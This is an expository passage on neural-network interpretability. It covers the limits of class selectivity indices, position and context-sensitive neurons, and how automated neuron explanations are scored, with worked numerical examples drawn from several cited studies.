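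The reported false alarm rate of 99 per cent doesn't fit the definition Gale and colleagues give in their methods, which is the share of non-class images above the threshold. With an informedness of 0.82, that share can't exceed 18 per cent, so the reported figure must be the share of images above the threshold that are non-class. Even then, 99 per cent is slightly too high. Because 72 butterflies had an activation of zero, no positive threshold can have a hit rate above 94.2 per cent, so at most 12.2 per cent of non-class images can be above the threshold. That allows about 88,000 false alarms against 1,169 hits, or 98.7 per cent. The discrepancy hardly affects their argument.

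An informedness of 0.82 is good evidence that butterflies tend to activate fc6.1199 more than other images do. It does not show that a butterfly is probably present whenever the unit is active. On ImageNet, that holds only for the very highest activations, which 95 per cent of butterfly images never reach. Gale and colleagues suggest that the unit responds to some unknown feature that is more common in Monarch butterflies than elsewhere, which fits all the numbers better than "butterfly detector" does. Their strictest measure, recall with perfect precision, is somewhat suspect because a single mislabelled photograph could ruin a unit's score. But they report a similar pattern when they allow 5 per cent of false alarms, so stray images are not the whole explanation.

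A later study, *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025), gives a reason not to conclude that informedness is simply the better measure. It tested 18 ways to score a description of a unit. One test deletes half of a concept's labels at random, which makes the concept too narrow, and checks whether the score falls as it should. The difference between the mean activation with and without the concept was among the scores that failed the study's tests. The butterfly unit shows why. If we remove the label from half of the butterflies, the half that keep it still average about 39.2. The other half join more than 720,000 unlabelled images and raise their mean only from 1.63 to 1.67. The class selectivity index would fall only from 0.920 to about 0.918.

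Informedness would barely move either, for the same reason. It compares a rate within the class with a rate outside it, so it doesn't depend on the size of the class, and a label covering half of a rare class scores about the same as one covering all of it. Informedness therefore scores units with rare classes fairly, but it can't show whether the label covers everything the unit responds to. Of the 18 measures, five passed both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union, and the area under the precision-recall curve. The two studies use different terms for the share of strongly activating images that belong to the class. Gale and colleagues call it precision, while Oikarinen and colleagues call it recall because they treat the label as a prediction of the neuron's activity.

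### Negative values and tails

All of this assumes that activations are never negative. Morcos and colleagues used ReLU in every layer but the output, so their class means couldn't be negative. With means of 3 and −2 the index would be 5, and with means of 2 and −2 its denominator would be zero. The index therefore needs to be modified before it is applied to gated neurons or to values from before the nonlinearity, since both can be negative.

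When a neuron takes both positive and negative values, its average doesn't show which words produce the extremes. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied models whose training forces most of the weights to zero, which leaves few enough connections to examine one by one. In one such model, trained on simple stories, neuron 2461 has a mean of −2.0 before the nonlinearity and a standard deviation of 1.1. Its highest values, between 3.5 and 3.9, occur mostly on verbs of speech such as "announced", "whispered" and "said". Its lowest, between −7.2 and −6.4, occur mostly on "is" and "are".

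Both ends of the neuron's activation range are at least four standard deviations from the mean, but you can't see either from the mean alone. For example, the average of 3.7 and −7 is −1.65, which is close to the neuron's usual level. A token lookup table would show both extremes better, as long as someone checks its lowest averages as well as its highest. A table that lists only the highest averages would probably include the speech verbs and omit "is" and "are".

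Adding the standard deviation gives little information about the tails, and so about how often the neuron switches on. By Cantelli's inequality, a mean of −2.0 and a standard deviation of 1.1 guarantee only that at most 23 per cent of the values are above zero. The share would be about 3.5 per cent if the values followed a bell curve, but Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim describe them as strongly skewed, so that figure may not hold.

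The negative tail matters less after the neuron's value passes through GELU, which turns 3.7 into 3.7, −2 into about −0.05, and −7 into practically zero. Later layers therefore receive almost the same number from this neuron on "is" as on an average word. The −7 is informative about the neuron's input, since something in the context is pushing the value far down, but the neuron does not signal "is" to the rest of the network.

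The single number also combines several influences. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim removed the 20 most influential of the neuron's 86 non-zero input weights one at a time, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model describe those places. Six weights were tied to speech verbs and raised the activation. Three lowered it around verbs of thinking such as "believed", one lowered it around "would" and "could", seven were tied to commas and full stops, and three to narrower patterns. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim attribute much of the negative tail on "is" and "are" to the punctuation weights, because in these stories those words tend to come soon after a comma or full stop. Some of the descriptions are weak. The one for "would" and "could" accounted for only 27 per cent of its weight's effect.

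"Speech-verb detector" fairly describes this neuron's highest activations, but the label has the same gap as "butterfly detector". It is based on examples from contexts with strong activations, which don't show how often the neuron's activation is −2 on "said".

### Warning signs

A claim that a unit detects something deserves a second look in any of these cases:

- It rests on a high selectivity index, and the authors don't report how often the unit is exactly zero, inside the class and outside it.
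- The dataset has hundreds of classes, and nobody gives the mean for the runner-up. The unit may have dozens of favourites.
- The evidence is a list of top examples with no hit rate. Ask what share of all the butterflies, or all the occurrences of "said", activates the unit that strongly.
- The class with the highest mean and the strongest individual examples point to different things, as with the monitors and the retriever.
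- There is a false alarm rate without a denominator. A share of the other images and a share of the images above threshold can be 10 and 98 per cent for the same unit.
- Activations can be negative, but the authors show only the highest ones, or don't say whether they measured before or after the nonlinearity.
- The text moves from what activates the unit to what the network uses it for. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, list the belief that a neuron is responsible for a clearly delineated part of the task among the assumptions that striking pictures of single neurons encourage. Class means can't test it.

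## Lost information about where a neuron fires

The neuron in the running example outputs 5 on one in five occurrences of A and 0 on the rest. Its variance on A shows that something other than the token affects its output, but doesn't identify what. The 5s could all occur at the start of a text, after a comma, or in texts written in British English, and the average and variance would be the same in each case. To distinguish these cases, a researcher has to split the occurrences of A by a second property and check whether the variance within the groups drops.

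### Position in the text

In texts of five tokens where A and B are equally likely at every position, a neuron might output 5 when the first token is A and 0 otherwise. The token alone explains 11 per cent of the variance in its output, as before. The average activation is 2.5 at the first position and 0 at the other four, so position alone explains 44 per cent. Token and position together explain 100 per cent, because they fully determine the output. The separate shares add up to 56 per cent, so a researcher who tested each property by itself would miss almost half of the variance.

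In longer texts the average hides the effect almost completely. If a text has 2,048 tokens and A is as likely to come first as anywhere else, only one A in 2,048 is at the start. The table's entry for A falls from 1 to about 0.002, and the neuron looks as if it never fires.

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, searched for position neurons in OPT, a family of language models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They had noticed some neurons that never fired except at the first few positions of a text. OPT uses ReLU, so a neuron is "on" whenever its activation isn't zero. Voita and colleagues ran texts of exactly 2,048 tokens through the models, taken from Wikipedia, a set of mathematics problems and a collection of computer code. They recorded how often each neuron was on at each position and calculated the mutual information between the two:

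I = (1/T) · Σ [ f_p log(f_p / f) + (1 − f_p) log((1 − f_p) / (1 − f)) ], summed over positions p.

Here T is 2,048, f_p is the share of texts in which the neuron is on at position p, and f is the share over all positions. I is zero if the neuron is on equally often at every position. It reaches its maximum of one bit if, for example, the neuron is always on in the first half of the text and always off in the second.

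Voita and colleagues kept the neurons with I above 0.05. Chance alone can't produce such a value on a corpus of reasonable size, since with a million tokens the small-sample excess would be about 0.001. But the threshold excludes neurons that fire at very few positions, however reliably they do so. A neuron that is on only at the first position of every text depends entirely on position, but its I is only 0.004 because it is off almost all the time. To pass, it would have to be on at all of the first 18 positions (12 if the logarithm is to base 2). The test would therefore miss the most extreme examples of the kind of neuron that prompted it. Dividing I by the entropy of the on/off variable solves this, since the result is 1 for any neuron whose on/off state depends only on position.

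The neurons that passed showed four patterns:

- Oscillatory neurons switch on and off repeatedly along the text. In the clearest cases the neuron is on in certain ranges of positions and off in all others.
- Some neurons are always on in one stretch of the text and always off in another, usually before and after a single switching point.
- Others reach only one of these extremes. They may never fire in a certain range, for example, and depend on the content elsewhere.
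- The rest fire more often at some positions than at others, with no range in which they are always on or always off.

The second layer of the smallest model contains ten strongly oscillatory neurons. Their ranges have similar shapes, each shifted along the text relative to the next, and all ten are needed to cover every position. The set of neurons that are on therefore indicates roughly how far into the text a token is. A token lookup table would not show this, because a common word occurs about equally often in all ranges. For any one of these neurons, every common word would get nearly the same average, and a reader would probably conclude that the neuron responds to nothing in particular.

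Voita and colleagues used three kinds of text, which helps separate the effect of position from the effect of content. In a single corpus, the two are correlated. Program files tend to begin with import statements, so a neuron that responds to import statements would appear to depend on position in a corpus of code, but it wouldn't show the same pattern on Wikipedia. A neuron whose pattern is the same in all three corpora is much more likely to depend on position itself.

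A result from one model may not hold for another. Oscillatory neurons were the most common type of position neuron in models below 6.7 billion parameters and absent from the larger ones. When Voita and colleagues trained the smallest model from scratch on a smaller dataset, oscillatory neurons were present after 300,000 training batches but not after 50,000 or 150,000. A version they trained without explicit position information still developed neurons with strong position patterns, though no oscillatory ones, so a model's design alone doesn't justify skipping the check for position neurons.

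The on/off test also ignores the size of the activation. A neuron that outputs 1 throughout the first half of every text and 10 throughout the second half is always on, so its I is zero. Plotting its average activation at each position would reveal the difference. Gurnee and colleagues applied the procedure of Voita and colleagues to GPT-2 models and plotted these averages, with a band for the standard deviation. They found a similar variety of position neurons, concentrated in the first three layers.

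Repairing a lookup table by adding position is harder than detecting the problem. 50,000 tokens and 2,048 positions make about 100 million combinations, as many as there were tokens in Gurnee and colleagues' whole corpus. Grouping positions into a few broad ranges is more practical, for instance the first position, the next twenty and the rest.

Grouping activations can't separate the effect of a token from the effect of its position if the token occurs at only one position. The marker at the beginning of a sequence is always first, so its average activation can't show whether a neuron responds to the marker or to the first position. This marker accounts for most of the activations of many OPT neurons, and Voita and colleagues left it out when they looked for neurons that detect particular tokens. A researcher can test the two explanations by running the same texts without the marker or with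 it inserted in the middle.

### The preceding words

Now let the neuron output 5 whenever the previous token is a comma, and 0 otherwise. Some words follow commas much more often than others, so the lookup table will look meaningful (the percentages are invented):

| Current token | Share of its occurrences that follow a comma | Average activation |
|---|---|---|
| which | 60% | 3.0 |
| but | 40% | 2.0 |
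| the | 4% | 0.2 |
| of | 0% | 0.0 |

A reader of this table would probably describe the neuron as one for words that introduce clauses. That label is plausible but wrong, which makes the table worse than one that looks like noise. The neuron outputs 0 on "which" in 40 per cent of cases, and it would output 5 on "of" if a comma ever came before it. Grouping the outputs by the previous token explains all of them.

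The comma neuron that Gurnee and colleagues found in GPT-2 Medium behaves approximately like this one. They looked for more such neurons by shifting every label by one position, which is also an easy way to detect the loss. The researcher computes the explained share with labels for the current token, computes it again with labels for the previous token, and compares the two. Gurnee and colleagues show another 25 previous-token neurons. They searched only among neurons with close counterparts in separately trained models, about 1 per cent of the total in GPT-2 Medium, so we can't infer how common previous-token neurons are in general.

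A table of averages for every pair of tokens would need 2.5 billion entries, most of them empty. Yes/no labels such as "contains a comma" avoid this because each one creates only two groups, but someone has to think of the right label first.

Voita and colleagues tested whether the current token is enough to predict when a neuron fires. They counted a neuron as a token detector if it met two conditions. First, no more than five tokens could account for 95 per cent of its activations. Second, at least 95 per cent of its activations had to come from tokens that turned it on at least 95 per cent of the times they appeared. The neuron in the running example fires only on A, so it meets the first condition, but it fails the second because it is on for just 20 per cent of the A's. The largest OPT model has 5,351 token detectors among more than two million neurons. For these detectors, a table with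 one entry per token loses very little information about when the neuron fires, although it may lose information about how strongly it fires.

Voita and colleagues then applied the same kind of test to runs of three tokens, allowing up to 50 different runs per neuron. A neuron that fails the test on single tokens but passes it on runs of three depends on the two preceding tokens as well as the current one. Larger models had more of these neurons, and the number of runs with a dedicated neuron jumped at 30 billion parameters. Both searches covered only the first half of each network, where they expected such simple patterns.

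### The surrounding text

Some neurons depend on dozens or hundreds of earlier words at once, so a short run of tokens can't show what makes them fire. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* describes a way to find such neurons in the first layer of GPT-2 Small almost entirely from the model's weights.

The method relies on how attention works. Before the neurons of a layer compute their activations, the layer's attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens. Each head assigns a weight to every token up to the current one, and the weights add up to 1. In the first layer, the weight of token i is approximately

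pos_i · content_i / Σ_j (pos_j · content_j),

where pos_i depends on how far back the token is and content_i on which token it is. The denominator is the difficulty, because it depends on every token in the text. As long as it varies, nobody can say how much the word "colour" contributes without knowing the rest of the text.

Six of the twelve heads in the first layer spread their weights over a long stretch of text and depend only weakly on which tokens it contains. For these heads, the denominator is a kind of average over many tokens, so it changes little from one text to another. The method measures it on one ordinary "calibration text" and then treats it as a constant, which gives each word in the vocabulary a fixed contribution to each neuron that follows from the weights. A neuron's input from its surroundings is approximately the sum of these contributions, with nearer words counting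 somewhat more. The calculation assumes that the current token is "the" and is in the middle of the model's 1,024-token window.

A researcher can then sort the vocabulary by contribution. For neuron 704, the highest contributions include "British", "favour", "colour", "whilst" and "NHS", and the lowest include "favor", "color", "Texas", "gotten" and "baseball". Commonwealth English therefore raises the activation and American English lowers it, though each word changes the sum only slightly. The method found this neuron even though it did not fire on the calibration text. The study found neurons for astronomy, religious texts and computer code in the same way.

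The study compared the approximation with the six heads' actual contribution on 1,000 random web texts. Across the context-sensitive neurons, the median correlation was 0.95 and the median share of unexplained variance was 14 per cent. These are good results for the heads' contribution, but they don't measure how well the method predicts a neuron's activation, which also depends on the current token and the other six heads. The approximation is less accurate for texts with an unusual proportion of very common words. On the Bible, it systematically underestimated the contribution to the religious neuron. It covers only the first layer. According to the study, models with rotary position encoding, which mixes position into the comparison between tokens, are significantly more complex to analyse.

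A per-token average would give a misleading picture of a neuron like 704. Suppose, to simplify, that it outputs 2 on every token of a Commonwealth text and 0 on every token of an American one, and that a fifth of the corpus is Commonwealth:

| Token | Share of its occurrences in Commonwealth texts | Average activation |
|---|---|---|
| colour | 95% | 1.9 |
| the | 20% | 0.4 |
| color | 5% | 0.1 |

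Most of the neuron's activation falls on ordinary words, because it also outputs 2 on every "the" in a British text, and "the" is far more common than "colour". But British spellings come first when the lookup table is sorted by average, so the obvious label would be "detector of British spelling". The list from the weights also has "colour" near the top, but it ranks words by how much they raise the neuron's activation on later tokens, whereas the lookup table gives the activation on the word itself.

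One way to detect this loss is to pick a single common token, such as "the", and compare its activations within documents and between them. All of the simplified neuron's variance on "the" lies between documents, whereas most of the comma neuron's would lie within them, because nearly every document contains some instances of "the" after a comma and many more elsewhere. If most of the variance is between documents, the summary is missing some property of the text, which the researcher still has to identify by finding a document label that explains the variance. Gurnee and colleagues used labels that record where each text in their corpus came from, together with hand-named topics. They found neurons that are active only in medical abstracts, and many that are always active in text that isn't in English. They also say that these labels leave many interpretable neurons uncategorised.

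### Location in an image

Image researchers run into the same problem when they reduce a feature map to one number. Suppose two channels each produce a 7 by 7 map. The first map has one cell of 49 and zeros elsewhere, while every cell in the second is 1. Both maps average 1, although the first channel may be responding to a small object and the second is equally active across the whole image.

A map of 49 cells with one cell at 49 and the rest at 0 has the same mean as a map with every cell at 1. The maximum separates these two maps (49 against 1), but it doesn't separate the first from a map with every cell at 49. Neither the mean nor the maximum changes if the active cell moves from the top left corner to the bottom right. The ratio (Σa)² / Σa², with sums taken over the cells, is a simple way to detect a peak that the mean hides. If activations are never negative, it gives the effective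 number of active cells, which is 1 for the first map and 49 for the second.

The mean also mixes the strength of a response with the size of the object. If a butterfly covers three cells in one photograph and twelve in another, and each of those cells outputs 5, the means are 0.31 and 1.22, even though the channel responded equally strongly to both butterflies. A class whose members usually fill the frame therefore tends to have a higher mean than one whose members appear in the distance, and this difference affects any index built on class means, such as the class selectivity index.

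Keeping all 49 cells and averaging each one over the images of a class preserves the location only if the object is always in the same place. Suppose the first channel's single peak falls in a different cell in each of 49 photographs. Every cell of its average map is then 1, and the map is identical to the second channel's. It helps to separate the cells that lie on the object from those that don't, which requires images with the object's outline marked. A researcher can then compare the average activation on butterfly cells with the average on background cells, and the size of the butterfly no longer matters.

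### Which tokens to average over

The same choice arises in text models when the property of interest belongs to a whole input. For example, if a model computes a neuron's activation at hundreds of tokens per photograph, anyone who wants the neuron's average activation for sad photographs first has to decide which tokens to use. The formula in *FearCaut-Qwen* averages over a selected set of tokens. The set can contain a single token, in which case the activations at all other tokens are ignored. The study compared two such choices, and they led to opposite conclusions about the early layers.

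The model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, received a photograph and a fixed prompt to choose between happiness, sadness, fear and neutral. At each layer, a linear classifier, called a probe, was trained to predict the photograph's label from the model's hidden vector at one token. The probe's accuracy shows whether information about the label is present at that layer. The four classes were the same size, so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.250.

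| Token at which the probe reads the vector | Accuracy at layer 0 |
|---|---|
| First token of the answer | 0.661 |
| Last token of the prompt | 0.250 |

The probe's accuracy in the first row comes from the model's own answer, so it isn't evidence that the model represents the emotion in a photograph from the very beginning. The first answer token is the start of that answer, and the model takes it in as input. At layer 0 the hidden vector contains little more than the identity of this token, so the probe only has to learn that the start of the word "sadness" goes with sad photographs. The probe can't do much better than the model's answers, which had a balanced accuracy of 0.657 on the held-out photographs, and its score is close to that.

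The last token of the prompt is the same for every photograph. At layer 0, attention has not yet brought in information from the image, so the probe receives practically the same vector each time and makes the same prediction. That prediction is right for one class in four, which gives an accuracy of exactly 0.250. Attention brings in image information in later layers, and accuracy at this token rises to 0.714 at layer 22. This rise is evidence that the model builds up information about the emotion across layers, and probing the first answer token instead would have obscured it.

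The choice of token affects averages for single neurons as well as the probe, which reads a whole vector. The study also ranked neurons by comparing their mean activations for different emotions, again at the last prompt token. If it had measured them at the first answer token instead, a neuron that responds only to the word "sadness" would have had a high mean for sad photographs and could have been mistaken for one that recognises sadness in an image.

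Measuring activations at a fixed token at the end of the prompt avoids this leak but misses responses at other tokens. A neuron that fires strongly on the part of the image showing a frightened face, and is silent everywhere else, has a mean of zero for fear. Averaging over all the prompt tokens would include that neuron's response but dilute it, as the mean of a feature map does. It would also make layer 0 a less useful check, because the model's vision component has already processed the photograph by then. The vectors at the image tokens therefore differ between photographs, and a probe on the average could score above chance before the language layers have computed anything.

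## Scoring an explanation against recorded activations

A label such as "fires on colour words" implies predictions about new text. A researcher can test it by comparing those predictions with the neuron's recorded activations. There are several ways to score the comparison, and each can give a top score to a label with serious faults.

### Explain, simulate, correlate

The procedure that Bills and colleagues introduced in 2023 involves three language models. The subject model, GPT-2 XL, contains the neuron. The explainer, GPT-4, receives texts with the neuron's activation at every token and writes a short description. The simulator, again GPT-4, receives only the description and some text, and predicts an activation for each token. The simulation score is the correlation between the real activations a and the predictions s:

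r = Σ (aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √[ Σ (aᵢ − ā)² · Σ (sᵢ − s̄)² ].

The choice of texts affects both the writing and the scoring of explanations. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) report in their class notes, *Automated Interpretability*, that Bills and colleagues ran the subject model on 50,000 texts and wrote explanations from the 20 with the strongest activations, because random texts gave worse explanations. Random texts also cause problems in scoring, because most neurons rarely fire and a small sample may contain no activity. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported "top-and-random" scores. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) state in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* that each of these scores used ten excerpts, five with the neuron's top activations and five chosen at random.

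Two baselines were based on average activations. One used the token lookup table itself as the simulator, and in the other GPT-4 wrote an explanation from the table's top entries. If the table predicts better than the explanation written from it, something was lost in the wording or the simulation. If an explanation written from full texts predicts better than the table, it has probably captured something about context, because predictions from the current token alone can't beat the true conditional means. This limit applies only to text like the corpus used to compute the averages. For the neuron that fires on one A in five, a top-and-random sample contains a much larger share of A's on which it fires, so the conditional means are different there.

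Atkinson and Feucht describe the scores as generally quite low, and lower in deeper layers. In layer 10 the average neuron scored 0.147, which when squared gives about 2 per cent of the variance. Bills and colleagues searched the same layer for weighted combinations of neurons that GPT-4 could explain well, and these averaged 0.718. Scores dropped sharply for larger subject models. A low score can mean that the explanation is bad, that no short explanation exists, or that the simulator misapplied a good one. The third is plausible because GPT-4 still simulated less well than people did.

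### The ablation score

The simulation score compares two lists of numbers and ignores what the rest of the network does with the neuron. Bills and colleagues also defined a score that takes this into account. They replace the neuron's activations with the simulated ones, run the rest of the model, and measure how far its predictions of the next token move. Then they do the same with the neuron's mean activation in place of the simulated values:

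ablation score = 1 − E[AvgJSD(m(x, n = s(x)) ‖ m(x))] / E[AvgJSD(m(x, n = μ) ‖ m(x))].

Here m(x) is the model's ordinary predictions on text x, and the other two m terms are its predictions after each replacement. AvgJSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, averaged over the positions in the text. The score is 1 if the simulated activations leave the predictions unchanged, 0 if they change the predictions as much as the mean does, and negative if they change them more.

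Summaries differ on what μ is, and Atkinson and Feucht give both versions. Their prose refers to the mean activation "on each token", which suggests a lookup table, but their key to the formula defines μ as the mean over all tokens. The key is very probably right, because the formula writes μ as a constant, whereas a lookup table would depend on the text, as the simulated activations s(x) do.

The difference affects what a score of 0 means. If μ were a lookup table, the table would score 0 by definition, and any positive score would be evidence of information beyond the current token. When μ is a single overall mean, the table can score above 0. With squared error as a rough stand-in for the divergence, the overall mean leaves an error of 2.25 for the running neuron and the table leaves an error of 2, so the table would score 0.11. A slightly positive ablation score may therefore reflect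 only knowledge of which token is present.

The ratio is also unstable for a neuron with little effect on the output, because both divergences are then close to zero. Bills and colleagues found that ablation scoring took a lot of compute and mostly used the correlation, which they considered a reasonable proxy.

### What each score can detect

Suppose a neuron's real activations on eight tokens are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 4 and 10. The table shows four sets of predictions, each scored in three ways. The last column is one minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance, calculated from the unadjusted predictions.

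| Predictions | Correlation | Correct on whether it fires | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 4, 10 | 1 | 8 of 8 | 100% |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 1 | 1 | 8 of 8 | −11% |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0.61 | 8 of 8 | 37% |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 10, 4, 1, 1 | −0.05 | 8 of 8 | −109% |

Multiplying every prediction by the same positive number, or adding a constant to all of them, leaves the correlation r unchanged. Predictions that are exactly a tenth of the true activations therefore have a perfect correlation, though they can be worse estimates than always guessing the mean. This insensitivity to scale and offset is harmless if the explanation is only meant to show where the neuron fires more and where less. It matters if the predictions go back into the network, as in the ablation score.

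A yes/no test loses much more. It gives full marks to the last row, which has the weakest and strongest responses the wrong way round. Such tests became popular for sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express a model's activations using a much larger set of units, few of them active at a time. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) proposed two in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. In detection, a language model is given the explanation and a passage and predicts whether the passage activates the unit. In fuzzing, it is given the explanation and passages with certain tokens marked, and predicts whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the unit. Detection cost an estimated $588 per 100,000 units with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, against $3,600 for the cheaper form of simulation. Detection still seems to agree with human ratings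 about as well as simulation does. On 81 explanations, the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.59 for detection, 0.60 for simulation and 0.69 for fuzzing.

Paulo and colleagues justify yes/no scoring with an average. These units are almost always at zero, they argue, so one could capture most of the variance by predicting the mean non-zero activation whenever the unit should be active and zero otherwise. This is the third row of the table, and there it captures 37 per cent. More generally, if a unit is active in a fraction p of cases, and its non-zero activations have mean m and variance σ², the share captured is

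(1 − p)m² / [(1 − p)m² + σ²].

For a very rare unit, the share of variance captured by a perfect yes/no prediction is close to m² / (m² + σ²), where m and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the non-zero activations. Rarity alone therefore doesn't make the argument work, because the share depends on how much those activations vary relative to their mean. If their standard deviation is half their mean, the prediction captures 80 per cent of the variance. If the two are equal, it captures 50 per cent, and if the standard deviation is twice the mean, 20 per cent. Anyone who wants to rely on detection can easily check this ratio first.

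Tests that use only the strongest activations miss the rest of the range. For example, a neuron might output 9 in ten contexts about rivers, 3 in 90 contexts about money, and 0 in 900 others. If it is labelled "rivers", all ten of its strongest contexts fit the label. A sample of five top contexts and five random ones gives a perfect correlation whenever the random five include no money context, which happens 62 per cent of the time. Over all 1,000 contexts the correlation is still 0.71, although the label covers only a tenth of the contexts in which the neuron fires. Correlation gives great weight to the strongest activations, so it should be reported with the number of active cases the label covers.

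Paulo and colleagues looked for this effect by drawing ten test examples from each tenth of the range of non-zero activations, plus 100 examples on which the unit was silent. Explanations written from only the strongest examples were the best at rejecting silent contexts, but their accuracy fell steeply on weaker activations. Accuracy fell less for explanations written from examples across the range, but these were sometimes too broad to mean much. Testing on only the strongest activations would not have revealed these differences.

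### High scores and frequent errors

Only about 1,700 of GPT-2 XL's roughly 300,000 neurons had explanations with a simulation score of at least 0.8. Huang and colleagues randomly sampled 300 of these neurons and tested whether each one fires on everything its explanation names and on nothing else.

To test whether a neuron fires on what its explanation describes, Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and put each into a sentence. To test whether the explanation covers what the neuron fires on, they searched a large corpus for tokens that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the explanation covered them. In a manual check, over 95 per cent of the test sentences were valid. Neurons fired on 64 per cent of the strings that fit their explanations (precision), and the explanations covered 50 per cent of the strings on which the neurons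 fired (recall). The neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" in one test sentence, did not fire on "Thursday" in another, and fired on "Philadelphia" in a third.

Huang and colleagues show how an explanation can score near 1 despite errors like these. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and the explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The five top excerpts all contain "2000", so the mistake can lower the score only if "2001" appears in one of the five random excerpts. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance of that is 0.5 per cent.

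Two features of the test make the result look somewhat worse than it is. First, any activation above zero counts as firing, so an explanation is penalised for missing weak activity that it may never have been meant to cover. Bills and colleagues claimed only that an explanation scoring above 0.8 accounts for most of the neuron's top-activating behaviour. Second, Huang and colleagues found that the simulation score was almost unrelated (r = −0.1) to the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, but all 300 neurons had simulation scores between 0.8 and 1, and a relationship is hard to detect in such a narrow range. Neither feature explains why neurons were silent about a third of the time on strings that their explanations named.

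The second part of the study tested whether the network uses these neurons as the explanations suggest. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron represents the year, giving it the activation it has on the same sentence with "2000" should change the answer to 2001. Huang and colleagues built such tasks for numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, and intervened on growing sets of neurons, starting with those whose explanations scored highest. For most tasks, the neurons picked out by GPT-4's explanations had about as much effect as randomly chosen ones, but for numbers they had a larger effect. They found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer as expected.

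Another method, which chose neurons with high activation on tokens that express the concept and low activation on the other tokens in the test inputs, did far better. This is close to the comparison of averages behind the class selectivity index. In the first layer, the top 20 per cent of neurons by this measure accounted for 80 per cent of the effect. The comparison with the explanations isn't entirely fair, because only this method used the test inputs. Still, the result suggests that activations can help to locate a group of neurons that matters, even when the descriptions of single neurons are unreliable.

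GPT-4 wrote these explanations from top-activating examples, so averaging didn't cause their errors. But a researcher who writes labels from a lookup table would make some of the same errors and avoid others.

- A string that activates the neuron only sometimes is an error that averaging can cause. The running neuron's table puts A at the top. "Fires on A" then has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.2.
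- Averaging by token would expose a string that never activates the neuron. If it is always silent on "2001", the table shows a zero there, and nobody would add "2001" to the label. One average for all years together would hide it again.
- Averaging can also cause a label to leave out strings on which the neuron fires. A neuron that outputs 5 on "Philadelphia" in one context out of a hundred has an average of 0.05 there, too low for anyone to notice.
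- Vague wording has nothing to do with averages. More than 30 per cent of the explanations contain the phrase "related to", and it is hard to say what "pizza and related food items" rules out.
- The failed interventions don't come from averaging either. A complete record of every activation would still not show what later layers do with them. Bills and colleagues made this point about their own method: a neuron that fires on full stops might signal that a capital letter comes next, or it might help to count sentences.

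### Testing the scores themselves

All of these explanations date from 2023 and concern a model from 2019, so their error rates are weak evidence of what current explainers can do. The weaknesses of the scores still apply, because they follow from how the scores are calculated. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), Oikarinen and colleagues looked for such weaknesses systematically, using two tests. One deletes half of a concept's labels, as in the case of the butterfly unit. The other adds as many false labels as there are true ones, which makes the concept too broad. A score passes a test if it drops by at least 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90 per cent of neurons.

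Their introductory example has six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron fires on the first three. Recall is perfect for the right label, "pet", but also for "animal", since both cover every picture on which the neuron fires. Precision is perfect for "pet", "dog" and "cat". Intersection over union, which divides the number of pictures that have both the concept and an activation by the number that have either, is perfect only for "pet".

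The results for the scores in this section, averaged over experiments on vision and language models, were:

| Score | Drops when labels are missing | Drops when labels are added |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation on ordinary samples | 99% of neurons | 100% |
| Correlation on top-and-random samples | 88% | 60% |
| Recall (do the top inputs fit the label?) | 99% | 0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% |

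The second row is the sampling Bills and colleagues used for their more encouraging scores, and it fails for the reason Huang and colleagues gave. If a concept occurs in one input in a thousand, doubling its labels adds false labels to about one other input in a thousand. Oikarinen and colleagues sampled 25 top inputs and 25 random ones, so the random half has about a 2.5 per cent chance of containing a false label.

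The fourth row applies to detection. Paulo and colleagues test each explanation on equal numbers of activating and silent contexts, so accuracy equals balanced accuracy. An explanation that wrongly matches 5 per cent of silent contexts loses only 2.5 points. Yet if the unit is rarely active, as in the butterfly example, nearly everything the explanation matches will be a false alarm. Detection can rule out bad explanations with little compute, but a high detection score doesn't establish that an explanation is narrow enough.

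Oikarinen and colleagues also compared the scores on units whose function is known, such as the output unit for an image class. They measured how reliably each score ranks correct pairs of unit and label above incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect. Correlation came first with 0.88, although it fell to 0.66 on top-and-random samples. Cosine similarity came second with 0.87, but it is very sensitive to a neuron's average activation, so it is a poor choice for neurons whose resting level is far from zero.

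Passing both tests is a minimum requirement. The missing-labels test removes labels at random, so half of the strongest inputs lose theirs too, which is why recall passes it so easily. But explanations written from top examples tend to fit the strongest inputs and miss the weaker ones, as "rivers" did. A score that uses only the strongest inputs can pass the missing-labels test and still fail to detect this error.

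### Reaching the whole range at a reasonable cost

Scoring an explanation by correlation over a whole dataset requires a judgement about every input. Paying human raters to judge 50,000 images would cost about $600 for one explanation of one neuron. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) reduced this to $2.16 in *Beyond Top Activations*.

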